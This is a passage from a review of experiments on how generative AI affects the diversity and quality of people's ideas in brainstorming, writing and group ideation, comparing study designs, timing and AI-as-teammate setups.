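Different control groups may explain why Ashkinaze and colleagues found that AI increased the diversity of ideas while Doshi and Hauser found that it reduced it. Experiments on fixation found that people who see one another's ideas tend to stay close to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw only other people's ideas, while Doshi and Hauser's saw none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average distance between ideas is 0.80 when people see no ideas, 0.70 when they see only each other's,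 and 0.74 when some of the examples come from a model. Ashkinaze and colleagues would then report a gain of 0.04 and Doshi and Hauser a loss of 0.06, even if people behaved the same way in both experiments. Neither experiment had both control groups, so this explanation is untested, but it relies only on effects that other experiments have found.

The number of AI ideas people see explains less. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, more AI ideas led to more diversity, but in Doshi and Hauser's, access to five ideas made stories about as similar as access to one did. The variety of the examples may matter more than their number. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew their examples from a bank of several thousand ChatGPT ideas and mixed them with human ones, so few volunteers would have anchored on the same ideas.

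The tasks also rewarded different behaviour. A writer with eight sentences to fill has good reason to stay close to a story idea and extend it, whereas a volunteer who must submit an uncommon use for a tire can see that the ideas on the screen are already taken. Lee and Chung's participants who came up with a Build-a-Breeze Castle could not see that eight other people had done the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues stress the difference between asking a model for ideas and coming across them. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) found in *Partnering with Generative AI* that even among people who ask, the result depends on whether the person or the model leads.

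The measure of diversity is less likely to explain the conflicting results. Ashkinaze and colleagues got results in the same direction whether they used the mean distance between pairs of ideas or the distance to the center of the pool, and the second measure is close to Doshi and Hauser's. Embeddings are sensitive to wording, so they may exaggerate convergence when people paste ChatGPT's sentences, but Doshi and Hauser's writers couldn't paste and their stories still converged. The measure of quality matters more. Ashkinaze and colleagues scored only originality, whereas Doshi and Hauser found the largest gain in usefulness, so the finding that AI made ideas "different, not better" doesn't show whether the ideas became more practical.

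*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of model, task and users, and the criticism also applies to the experiments in this section. There is fairly strong evidence that diversity falls when people work separately and ask the same model the same question. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied people who already share ideas, so their result is more relevant to a team with a shared board than to a contest with separate entries.

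### From separate users to a conversation

In the chains that Ashkinaze and colleagues say simulate group brainstorming, influence runs only one way. The twentieth volunteer can react to the nineteenth's idea, but the nineteenth never sees the reaction. Nobody can ask what an idea means, object to it or return to improve it. Each volunteer also submits only one idea per object, so a badly timed suggestion can't interrupt a train of thought, and no one has to wait for a turn.

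Discussion could make a group either more or less likely to keep a repeated idea. If the nine people who proposed the Build-a-Breeze Castle had met, the second one to speak would have revealed that they shared a source, and the group might have dropped the idea. Or they might have taken the repetition as a sign that the idea was good, as independent agreement usually is. People who feel less responsible for an idea may also defend it less firmly when a colleague criticizes it. Experiments on people who work separately can't show which of these reactions is common.

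None of these experiments included a group that talked, either, so they don't show whether people with an AI assistant still do better apart than together. People who work apart do better partly because they think of different things. In the jar example, four employees working apart listed six uses each, which made a pool of 21, while a talking group listed 11. If three of each employee's six uses came from a model that gave all four the same three, the pool would shrink to 15 even if their other uses were all different. Working apart would then produce four more uses than talking instead of ten, and a talking group that used the same model might list more than 11.

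## Experiments on when AI ideas arrive and who leads

SIAM, the theory of memory search, predicts that a model's suggestions will anchor people less if they list their own ideas first, though those ideas may still become less varied if the model later rewrites them. Researchers have tested this by varying whether people see AI ideas, when they see them and how much of the work the model does.

### Whether AI ideas anchor people

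In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) used a standard design from fixation research. They gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind and helpful chatbot, and showed everyone an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters who did not know the experiment's purpose counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

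In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch shared 3.3 features with the example when people worked unaided, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Judging from interviews and logs, people seem to have fixated both when they wrote prompts and when they drew from the results, and some moved from copying the example to copying Midjourney's images. The evidence that Midjourney reduced the number and variety of sketches is weaker, with estimated probabilities of 76 and 86 percent, respectively. People copied almost as much with image search, so the cause may be outside material in general rather than AI.

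Text from a language model seems to affect how much people write more than what they write about. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 students, nearly all from an informatics department, spent ten minutes listing ways to reduce food waste. About half could request three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5, as often as they liked, and copy any of them into their lists. Including copied ideas, these students listed a median of seven ideas in five categories, compared with five ideas in three categories for students without AI. They wrote only four ideas themselves, but these covered about as many categories as the other students' ideas, and judges found them about as novel.

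SIAM predicts that a suggestion helps most when a person asks for it after running out of ideas, so students with the button should have written more ideas of their own, but they wrote fewer. Several said they had switched from inventing ideas to reading and choosing them, and some admitted to becoming lazy. Students who pressed the button more often also wrote less (*r* = −0.42), but this could be because people who have run out of ideas have more reason to press it. The drop from five ideas to four is close to the smallest effect that a study of 75 people can detect. If the drop is real, a manager who looked only at the longer lists would miss it.

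### Writing one's own ideas first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first. Those who wrote first produced more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), though this could be chance (p = 0.063). Their ideas overlapped less with the model's (a score of 0.65 against 0.90), and they took more credit for the result. The variety within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups.

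The lower overlap partly follows from the design, since the late users wrote their first three ideas before seeing any from the model. The score also rises with the number of AI suggestions a person requests, and people who had the model from the start may have requested more. A better test would compare only the ideas people wrote after seeing the model's. This would show whether writing ideas first makes people less likely to anchor on the model's suggestions or just adds a few ideas that the model could not have influenced. A team would benefit either way, but it would be safe to leave the model on afterwards only in the first case.

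People often prefer to start without AI. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* reports that some teams did not use the AI until they had ideas of their own, and one participant thought it should be used at the very end, as a check.

### Supplying the idea or refining it

The largest of these experiments separates having an idea from putting it into words. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, recruited 644 people. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different native languages. Each person wrote metaphors for four unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through a very boring class, by completing sentences that began "It feels like" and "This is because".

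One group worked without AI. A second group received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing, and could adopt, change or ignore them. The third group, which the researchers call AI refinement, wrote their own metaphor first and then received five suggestions for the explanation only. Another 351 people rated the results from 0 to 100 without knowing how the writers had worked. In the table, novelty combines ratings of novelty and surprise, and aptness combines ratings of the metaphor's fit and the explanation's quality. Similarity is how close each metaphor is to the average of the others in its pool, so a higher number means a less diverse pool.

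| | No AI | AI ideas | AI refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Similarity, non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Change in novelty, native speakers | – | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in novelty, non-native speakers | – | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Change in aptness, native speakers | – | +3.1 | +3.2 |
| Change in aptness, non-native speakers | – | +3.7 | +1.5 |

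AI ideas made the pool of metaphors less diverse, while refinement had no detectable effect on it. The second result is not very surprising, because writers in the refinement group had to finish their metaphors before the model offered anything. It mainly shows that people who expect help with the explanation don't put less thought into the metaphor. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, refinement made the texts more alike, by at least as much as AI ideas did. The model seems to make writers' work more similar in whichever part it helps to write.

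The prompt printed in the appendix for non-native speakers in the refinement group instructs GPT-4o to suggest metaphors as well as explanations. Unless this is a copying mistake, some of these writers' metaphors may not have been their own.

The gains in ratings were small. Even the largest, 4.8 points, was less than a fifth of a standard deviation of the individual ratings. For native speakers, AI ideas raised novelty by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 points near the top. Non-native speakers gained novelty only in the bottom fifth. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest metaphors but not the best. This fits the non-native speakers better than the native speakers, whose best metaphors also improved.

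Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more diverse pool of metaphors than native speakers, presumably because different languages have different stock metaphors. With AI ideas, the gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 and was no longer significant, but Dong and Yakura's direct test of whether it had changed was inconclusive (p = 0.28). The 84 non-native speakers who chose to work with the model in their native language had the most diverse metaphors in the two AI groups. However, their advantage over non-native speakers who used English was only 0.006, and people who chose their own language may have differed in other ways.

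### Simulating the writers

Dong and Yakura tested whether a model could replace a varied group of people by imitating them. They wrote a persona for every participant, with details such as age, education, income, native language and political orientation. They gave the personas to GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27b, and had each model complete the same four tasks. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one from people who had received AI ideas. The most diverse simulated pool, from Claude, reached about 75 percent of the diversity of the unaided writers' pool.

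The simulations improved when personas of people who had worked in another language wrote in that language and then translated, but they still fell short of human diversity. Raising the temperature also helped, until similarity levelled off at about 0.50, still 0.04 higher than in the least diverse human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 went below that, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

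This conflicts less than it seems to with Deng and colleagues, whose ordinary personas brought models level with people on a count of category combinations. By embeddings, which Dong and Yakura used, people were ahead in both experiments. Deng and colleagues' personas also had life histories, whereas an age and an income bracket tell a model little about what a person knows. Dong and Yakura did not have the models draft several answers and revise them to be more different, the step that took models past people on Deng and colleagues' main measure. The claim in Dong and Yakura's title that models "cannot simulate" human diversity therefore goes further than their evidence.

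### Drafts, feedback and questions

An experiment with advertising copy gives another reason not to have the model write the first draft. As *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) recounts, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertisements without AI, with a model that wrote drafts for them, or with a model that commented on their drafts. The model's drafts anchored the experts, whose advertisements became more generic. The comments closed the quality gap between non-experts and experts, but also made the non-experts' texts more similar to the experts'. Feedback may therefore cause some convergence too, though toward good practice rather than toward the model's first draft.

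Writing an idea before the model responds does not protect that idea if the model then rewrites it. Maier and colleagues asked 486 people for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Some had no AI, and some chatted freely with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The others wrote an idea first, and the model then responded in one of three ways. In the model-led version, it rewrote the idea in one pass, and the person could edit the result. In the suggestion version, it offered three alternatives and then three ways to develop the idea. In the question version, it offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions that the person had to answer to develop the idea. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results. The study measured diversity as the average distance of an idea from the others in its condition.

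| Version | Quality | Diversity across people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| Model rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |

Maier and colleagues had registered four predictions about the diversity of these pools, and one held. Questions led to more diverse ideas than rewriting, by 0.76 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues had also expected questions to lead to more diverse ideas than free chat, but the two pools were about equally diverse. Suggestions did not reliably lead to more diverse ideas than rewriting, and led to less diverse ideas than free chat.

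In a second experiment, 640 people invented a product for British students that would cost less than £40. Maier and colleagues added a version in which the model rewrote the idea in several steps, offering the person choices. Three of six predictions about diversity held. As in the first experiment, questions led to more diverse ideas than one-pass rewriting, though the difference was smaller (0.39 standard deviations). Suggestions led to more diverse ideas than both kinds of rewriting, by 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. Questions did not beat stepwise rewriting, and neither questions nor suggestions beat free chat. Suggestions may work better for inventing products than for finding uses for a given object.

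None of the predictions tested any version against having no AI, but in the first experiment Maier and colleagues compared each person's idea before and after the model's help. They measured how far it was from the average first idea in the same condition. This distance fell by 0.09 when the model rewrote ideas and by 0.03 when it made suggestions, and rose by 0.07 when it asked questions. In a sample of 20 conversations with the rewriting model, 90 percent of people accepted its version without developing it further. One participant in the question version had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras work in the dark, the idea became a system for detecting threats.

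Compared with no AI, developing ideas through questions raised quality by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second, while one-pass rewriting raised it by 0.55 and 0.50. The main drawback of questions was effort, which people rated at 60 out of 100, against 41 for rewriting. Free chat took less effort than questions and kept the pool of ideas diverse, but it did not improve quality in either experiment, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some of its variety came from ideas that ignored the limits of the task. In the second experiment, students were most willing to buy products developed through questions (2.51). They were slightly less willing to buy products the model had rewritten in one pass than products invented without AI (2.24 against 2.34), even though rewriting had raised the quality ratings.

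### Where a person's contribution survives

When a model does most of the work, which step a person takes over can matter more than whether a person takes part. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced short stories in six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate session of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each step. Readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the all-AI stories were more alike, with an average distance of 0.19 between stories written from the same prompt, compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories.

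The researchers then gave people one role at a time and left the rest to the model. With a human reviewer, the final stories were about as alike as the all-AI stories (a distance of 0.21), because the model's revisions made little use of the comments. Human drafts raised the distance to 0.28, human plans to 0.36 and human revisions to 0.40. Drafts and plans had led to similar diversity at first, but two rounds of AI revision removed more of the diversity the drafts had added. The people who wrote drafts had worked from the model's plan, which may have anchored them.

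The result for human revisers counts against a simple anchoring account. They received a polished AI story that readers would have rated highly, and they still removed or changed large parts of the plot. The researchers compared the all-human and all-AI chains in detail and found that people likewise dropped or transformed story elements more often, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated. However, the instructions asked revisers to add their own creativity, and an employee who is short on time and has a good-looking list from a chatbot may be less willing to make large changes.

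Human revision may also have lowered quality. Stories revised by humans had the lowest average creativity among the mixed chains, at 4.54, while stories reviewed by humans had the highest, at 5.33. After correction for multiple comparisons, no mixed arrangement differed significantly from the all-AI stories. But with only about 24 stories per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of half a point. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best balance, which is reasonable for someone who cares about both creativity and diversity, but the evidence that it doesn't lower quality is weak.

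### Showing people the common answers

Another approach leaves the order of work alone and warns people about answers the model gives everyone. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built an interface that collects 12 answers to a user's prompt and places them on a map, where a yellow zone marks where answers cluster. A slider makes the model write farther from that zone by subtracting a smaller model's word preferences from a larger model's and penalising phrases that recur in the 12 answers. The system also blocks very improbable words to keep the text readable.

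On the strong setting, answers to brainstorming prompts were 119 percent farther from the center of the common answers than ordinary output was. For creative writing they were 85 percent farther, and the steered answers were also farther from each other (0.49 versus 0.40), so they had not just clustered around a different point. Sixteen regular AI users found the strongly steered texts more useful and more coherent than ordinary output.

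But when Khan and Wester asked these users what the yellow zone meant, before explaining it, only four knew it marked where answers cluster. Six thought it marked the best answers. If more than a third of users read a warning as a recommendation, it could increase homogenization, and Khan and Wester advise labelling the zone "common". Their participants rated finished texts rather than writing their own, so the study can't show whether seeing common answers makes people avoid them. SIAM gives a reason to doubt that it does, because when a person reads 12 common answers, each one also acts as a cue.

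### What each order of work costs

The table compares how each order of work affects the diversity of ideas across people and the average quality of those ideas.

| Order of work | Diversity across people | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests ideas, then the person writes | Lower than without AI | Slightly higher than without AI |
| The person has an idea, then the model rewrites it in one pass | Lower than with questions | Highest for new uses of car features, level with questions for student products |
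| The person has an idea, then the model asks questions | Higher than with one-pass rewriting | Clearly higher than without AI |
| The person has an idea, then the model helps to explain it | Ideas as diverse as without AI, wording more alike | Higher for native speakers, little changed for non-native speakers |
| The person plans, then the model writes and revises | About halfway between all-AI and all-human | No detectable difference from all-AI |

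The best-supported advice is to keep the model from supplying or rewriting ideas, which rests on three preregistered experiments with about 1,800 people in total. This requires people to go first, but the rewriting condition shows that going first is not enough. Delaying the AI's ideas has less support as a remedy on its own, because the one direct test was small and did not compare the ideas of different people. Nobody has compared a period of working alone against a warning, which is the comparison needed to test SIAM's prediction about warnings.

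Questions from the model seem to be the remedy that lowers quality least, though both experiments come from one research team and one chatbot design. How much quality is lost by leaving ideas to people also depends on who they are. In the metaphor experiment, native speakers' least novel metaphors improved almost as much with refinement (6.3 points) as with AI ideas (7.5 points). Non-native speakers' least novel metaphors improved only when the model supplied the ideas, so a rule that reserves ideas for people would disadvantage those writers most.

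## Experiments with an AI as a partner or member of the group

When people consult a model separately, nobody else can react to what it writes, so researchers have begun to include the model in the exchange, either as one of two partners who take turns or as an extra contributor to a shared board. The first setup tests whether a chatbot is a better partner than a colleague, while the second tests whether a team gains anything from adding a model. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a field experiment on company teams, but most of the controlled evidence comes from students.

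### A model that posts to the group's board

La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, added an AI model to groups of students on an information systems course at a Swiss university. The 96 students worked in 23 groups of up to five, each designing a digital product for a social or environmental problem it had chosen. They had 15 minutes to type ideas of up to 200 characters onto an anonymous shared board, and could also talk. In some groups, members saw each idea as soon as it was posted, while in others they worked in rounds and saw each other's ideas only when a round ended.

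GPT-4o joined some groups of each kind as an AI member. Its prompt contained the group's problem and the ideas so far. In live sharing, it posted one idea for every three from the students, and in groups that worked in rounds, it posted two ideas per round. Its posts had a label and a coloured border. For comparison, the other groups used the same board without an AI member.

The model's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students' ideas averaged 0.44. The table shows how the model's presence changed what the students themselves wrote, in standard deviations, with 94 percent intervals in brackets.

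| | Live sharing | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas per student | −0.61 (−1.22 to −0.07) | +0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) |
| Originality of students' ideas | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |

Only the drop in the number of ideas in live sharing is clearly different from zero. The loss of originality in rounds is likely but small.

A manager who looked only at the board might not notice either loss. If students' ideas average 0.44 and the model adds one idea scoring 0.64 for every three of theirs, the board averages 0.49. If the students' scores also fall by 0.17 standard deviations, about 0.03 points, the board still averages 0.47.

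La Scala and colleagues think that production blocking caused the loss of ideas in live sharing, because the model's posts appeared while students were thinking and broke their concentration. In rounds, the posts arrived only at set moments, and the number of ideas did not fall. This fits SIAM, in which an interruption can end a train of thought. But groupmates' posts interrupt people too. The researchers expected about six ideas per student, so each member of a group of four would see 18 ideas from the others and eight from the model. If those eight caused the loss, they were probably more distracting than groupmates' ideas, perhaps because of the label and the border.

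They attribute the loss of originality in rounds to free riding. If the model's ideas are very good, students may leave the hard thinking to it. That is possible, but free riders usually write less, and the students in rounds wrote at least as many ideas with the model as without it.

Both explanations are uncertain because each of the four conditions had its own classroom and facilitator. The groups that shared ideas live without a model produced far more ideas per person than groups in any other condition, and they are the baseline for both the loss of 0.61 standard deviations from adding the model to live sharing and the loss of 0.79 from working in rounds instead of live when no model was present. A single lively classroom or an encouraging facilitator could have produced both losses.

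La Scala and colleagues also analysed the number of ideas per student and the originality of each idea, because they had too few groups to compare whole groups. Students who share a board influence each other, so 24 students in six groups provide less information than 24 students working independently. Intervals that accounted for this would be wider than those in the table, where the interval for the number of ideas in live sharing already comes within 0.07 of zero.

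The experiment did not measure the diversity of each group's pool of ideas. It also had no nominal groups, so it can't show whether four people and a model do better on a shared board than four people who write alone and add the model's list afterwards. Given the classic results on production blocking, that comparison would be useful to a company deciding whether to hold a meeting.

### A chatbot in place of a human partner

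Clin Lai, Simone Luchini, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Roger Beaty measured diversity, but they compared human partners with chatbot partners. They randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with a chatbot (72 pairs). Partners took turns listing uses for objects such as a brick or a fork, and also wrote stories. In *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) interviewed Lai and Beaty for Penn State University about the results.

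Human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object, and pairs of a person and a chatbot about 12. The pairs with a chatbot also seemed more original, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the ideas. The chatbot's ideas were about 13 words long and people's about three. For a brick, a person might write "make red paint", and a chatbot "brick ground into red pigment for a mural that a whole street paints". The longer version sounds more inventive, although the use is almost the same.

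PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a separate experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 students in Germany. Pairs of people had more original ideas than people who worked with ChatGPT or searched the internet. According to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*, an automated scorer disagreed with the human judges and favoured the ChatGPT users, whose answers were longer. Length may also have inflated the AI member's score of 0.64 on the students' board, where ideas could run to 200 characters, or about 30 words. La Scala and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between their automated scores and the average of two human raters, but detail can sway people too.

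When Lai and coauthors pooled everyone's ideas, those from pairs with a chatbot were more alike than those from human pairs. Some of this difference is expected, because the 72 chatbot sessions draw on one model while the 68 human pairs contain 136 different people. More importantly, even when the researchers left out the partner's ideas, people who worked with another person had more varied ideas than people who worked with a chatbot. This gap grew during the session, because ideas became more varied with both kinds of partner but more so in human pairs.

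Lai and Beaty suggest that people may have been less engaged when their partner was a chatbot. Or the human partner may have helped, while the chatbot did no harm. For example, a colleague who keeps bees might mention honey, which may lead the other person to think of wax, pollen and seeds. An experiment would also need people working alone to separate these explanations. Neither researcher gave a figure for the gap in diversity, so it is hard to say how much an employee would lose by choosing the chatbot.

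Practice alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Rice Business describes an experiment in which people proposed solutions to problems such as climate change over ten consecutive rounds. Those who worked alone became more creative with repetition, while those who worked with a chatbot levelled off. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) adds that the partnerships improved over time when people received instructions on developing ideas together with the AI. This supports the evidence that it helps when a model questions and develops a person's idea. However, the judges rated creativity, which can rise even as people's ideas become more alike.

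### A model that broadens or deepens

*Designing AI for team ideation* (Xiao, Chen and Liu) compared a chatbot partner that broadened the discussion with one that deepened it. In response to "terrarium", the first might suggest "phone speaker" and the second "terrarium with a lamp in the lid". In the experiment, 26 pairs of students, most of them in design, spent 20 minutes brainstorming improvements to campus life and then 10 minutes turning one idea into a sketched design. Each pair did this twice, once with each chatbot. For half of the pairs the chatbot posted ideas unprompted, and for the other half it answered only when asked.

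A researcher in another room secretly operated the AI, which participants believed ran by itself. The researcher used ideas written by ChatGPT and software that measured how close each idea was to the pair's discussion. This gave the researchers tight control over how broad the suggestions were. Every pair had an AI, so the experiment can show which design works better but not whether any design is better than having no AI.

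Pairs scored 17.4 for fluency with the broadening model and 11.3 with the deepening one. Some of that gap comes from how Xiao and colleagues calculated fluency. They gave modifications of an idea a weight of 0.7 and supplements to it a weight of 0.3, so twelve new ideas would score 12, while four new ideas with eight supplements would score 6.4. A model that encourages people to extend their ideas will therefore tend to lower the score. Pairs' adoption of the model's content was also about six times as high with the broadening model (0.225 against 0.037 on the researchers' measure), so some of the additional ideas were probably the model's own.

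Xiao and colleagues used the similarity software to choose the model's suggestions, but did not use it to measure how much the ideas on a pair's list differed from one another. Their closest substitute for a diversity measure was the number of links between a pair's ideas, based on two researchers' judgments of which ideas followed from which. The ideas were more closely connected with the deepening model (1.22 links per idea) than with the broadening model (0.76).

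Two experts then rated the finished designs without knowing which model each pair had used. The broadening model led to more practicable designs (76.9 against 71.5) and the deepening model to more complete ones (77.3 against 70.7). Innovation scores did not differ significantly, and the overall scores were almost equal, at 73.7 and 73.0. Pairs with 50% more ideas therefore did not produce clearly better designs, as one would expect if people are poor at picking the best idea from a longer list.

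Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model that broadens and posts unprompted leads to the best final designs. The evidence is thin. Based on their averages, that combination scored about 75.7, compared with 74.8 for a model that deepens and posts only when asked.

Some participants found the broadening model off-topic, and others complained that the deepening model copied their ideas. Participants also paid more attention to each other than to the AI and sometimes ignored its messages, perhaps because they talked face to face while the AI could only write. The same could easily happen in a meeting where a model posts to a screen on the wall.

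### Writing first and prompting together

In another arrangement, the group writes its own ideas before turning to a model. Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, tried this in February 2023 with 16 students, in five teams, who were looking for a semester project for their interaction design course. The students sat together but wrote silently, each adding at least six ideas to their team's online board. Each team then discussed the board and prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for ideas to add to it or build on it. Finally, the teams chose their favourites and developed them with GPT-3's help.

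Of the 148 ideas on the boards, students wrote 97, GPT-3 wrote 29, and the students and GPT-3 produced 22 together. Yet none of the five projects the teams chose came from students' ideas alone. Four, including a sleep mask that changes temperature and wakes commuters before their stop, combined students' ideas with GPT-3's. The fifth, a pillow that tracks posture, came from GPT-3.

This does not show that GPT-3's ideas were better. The teams were told to develop their ideas with GPT-3, so mixed origins were likely from the start, and no teams worked without a model for comparison. Three experts rated all the ideas from 1 to 5. The average innovation score was 2.79 for all ideas and 2.92 for the five chosen projects, so the teams chose ideas that were hardly more innovative than the rest, much as students did in older experiments without AI. Shaer and colleagues later tested GPT-4 as a judge.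 It gave the sleep mask 4.93 for innovation, while the experts gave it 2.00, so a team that relied on GPT-4 to pick its most innovative project would have chosen very differently from the experts.

To find out whether GPT-3 widened the range of ideas, the researchers pooled the ideas from all five teams and sorted the terms in them into clusters. The students' ideas had 20 clusters and GPT-3's had 21, of which 12 were shared. GPT-3 therefore added nine clusters to the students' 20, but these include buttons and dials, shapes and signs, and measurements such as diameter, which are details of a product rather than different products. The clusters that only students contributed include vehicles, clothing, food and games, which are closer to different areas of life.

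The students' opinions were similarly mixed. Half said that GPT-3 gave them a new or wider view of the problem, and almost a third called it redundant or uncreative. Because everyone wrote down ideas before prompting GPT-3, some students could see that it was repeating the team's own ideas.

### Searching for a hidden word

Groups that mix people and models have done best on a task with a correct answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), participants guessed a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the participant in each round started with the best guess from the round before.

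The experiment compared four kinds of game and had 503 participants. In the first, a different person played each round. In the second, one person played all ten rounds, and in the third, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round. In the fourth, each round was randomly assigned to a person or Gemini, and the people did not know that some of the guesses might come from a model.

Li and colleagues averaged the best score from each round over the game, on a scale where guessing the word itself scores about 202. Games that mixed people and Gemini averaged 87.8, and games with only Gemini averaged 65.3. Games with a chain of different people fell between the two and did better than games in which one person did everything.

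Gemini did badly by itself because it stayed close to the hint. It searched near the hint in 99 percent of rounds, whether the hint was good or bad, according to another language model's classification of the guesses. When the hidden word was "compass", its guesses clustered around musical instruments. People stayed close to a good hint but tried something unrelated when the hint was poor. In a mixed game, a person could steer the guesses away from musical instruments, and Gemini could then search the new area.

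The results for each kind of player support this account. People scored about the same in mixed games as in all-human games, while Gemini scored 0.62 standard deviations higher in mixed games than by itself. The advantage of mixed games over all-human ones must therefore come mostly from Gemini's rounds, many of which followed a round played by a person.

Some of the benefit came from having two different kinds of player. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8 when they played together, higher than either model alone but well below the 87.8 for people and Gemini together. The two models together did not use a wider range of words than Gemini did alone. More random word choice did not help, and neither did showing the models the full history of guesses.

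The mixed games succeeded partly by converging faster. They led in the early and middle rounds, but the chains of people caught up in rounds nine and ten, so an average over all ten rounds favors the mixed games. Distinct words made up 0.86 of the guesses in a game when a person played alone, 0.58 in mixed games and 0.37 when Gemini played alone. Games with a chain of people were also more varied than mixed ones. Less variety can be a good sign in this task, because guesses should become more alike as players approach the hidden word. If the jar company wants as many different products as possible, though, less variety is a drawback.

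The task resembles some company work in which the team can test every attempt, such as finding the lid that leaks least. Even then, the game makes teamwork easier than it is in practice, because an exact score determines which guess goes to the next player and nobody can pass on the wrong one. A team choosing among uses for a jar has no such score, and groups that chose by discussion did little better than chance.

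Results differ slightly for story writing, which has no hidden target. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, mixed networks of people and AI agents ended with the most varied stories. Li and colleagues also report that these networks wrote weaker stories than the AI agents at first but gradually improved.

### Checking the predictions from theory

SIAM and the research on productivity loss predicted how an AI member would change the ideas people produce. The predictions an experiment can test depend on which conditions it compared and whose ideas it used to measure diversity.

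| Experiment | Compared with | Diversity measured for |
|---|---|---|
| La Scala and colleagues | Groups without a model | Not measured |
| Lai and coauthors | Pairs of people | All pairs' ideas together, and people's own ideas without their partners' |
| Xiao and colleagues | The same pairs with a model that behaved differently | Each pair's ideas, by the links between them |
| Shaer and colleagues | No comparison group | All teams' ideas together, with people's and GPT-3's kept separate |
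| Li and colleagues | Chains of people, people alone and models alone | The guesses in each game |

Lai and coauthors found less variety in people's own ideas after a session with a chatbot, which is the best support for the prediction that groups using the same model will have more similar ideas of their own. Li and colleagues found the reverse within a single word game, where people used a larger number of different words alongside Gemini than in chains with only people. The two results are compatible. A person in the word game saw one guess at the start of a round and had a reason to move away from it if its score was low, whereas a person in a chatbot pair read a full idea on every turn and got no score. Li and colleagues also hid the model's presence, so their players could not leave the work to it.

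A group's ideas should range more widely when the model's ideas do, and Xiao and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Pairs had more loosely connected ideas with the broadening model than with the deepening one, though some of the difference comes from ideas they took from the model.

Evidence on timing is weaker. People should lose fewer ideas if they can ask for the model's suggestions when they run out of their own. Students on the shared board lost ideas when the model posted live but not when it posted between rounds, which fits this prediction. In a more direct test by Xiao and colleagues, pairs who had to ask for suggestions scored 15.2 for fluency, against 13.6 for pairs who received them unprompted. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with 13 pairs in each group it could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

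Theory also predicted that typed posts would not block anyone. If the loss in live sharing is real, that prediction was too simple, because people can lose ideas while reading as well as while waiting their turn. The shared-board experiment could not test whether a model reduces the fear of being judged, because all the ideas were already anonymous.

None of the five experiments varied the model's speed, so their results can't distinguish free riding from matching. La Scala and colleagues designed their model to keep pace with the students, so in live sharing, a group that slowed down also got fewer AI ideas.

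As predicted, people seemed to enjoy the sessions more with an AI member. Students whose groups had one rated the board as more useful and more pleasant than students in groups without one did, including in live sharing, where they wrote fewer ideas. They were rating the software, not the ideas, and novelty may explain part of the appeal. La Scala and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because novelty should mostly make a tool seem exciting, and the students also found the board more practical.

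## Experiments on how an AI member changes talk between the humans

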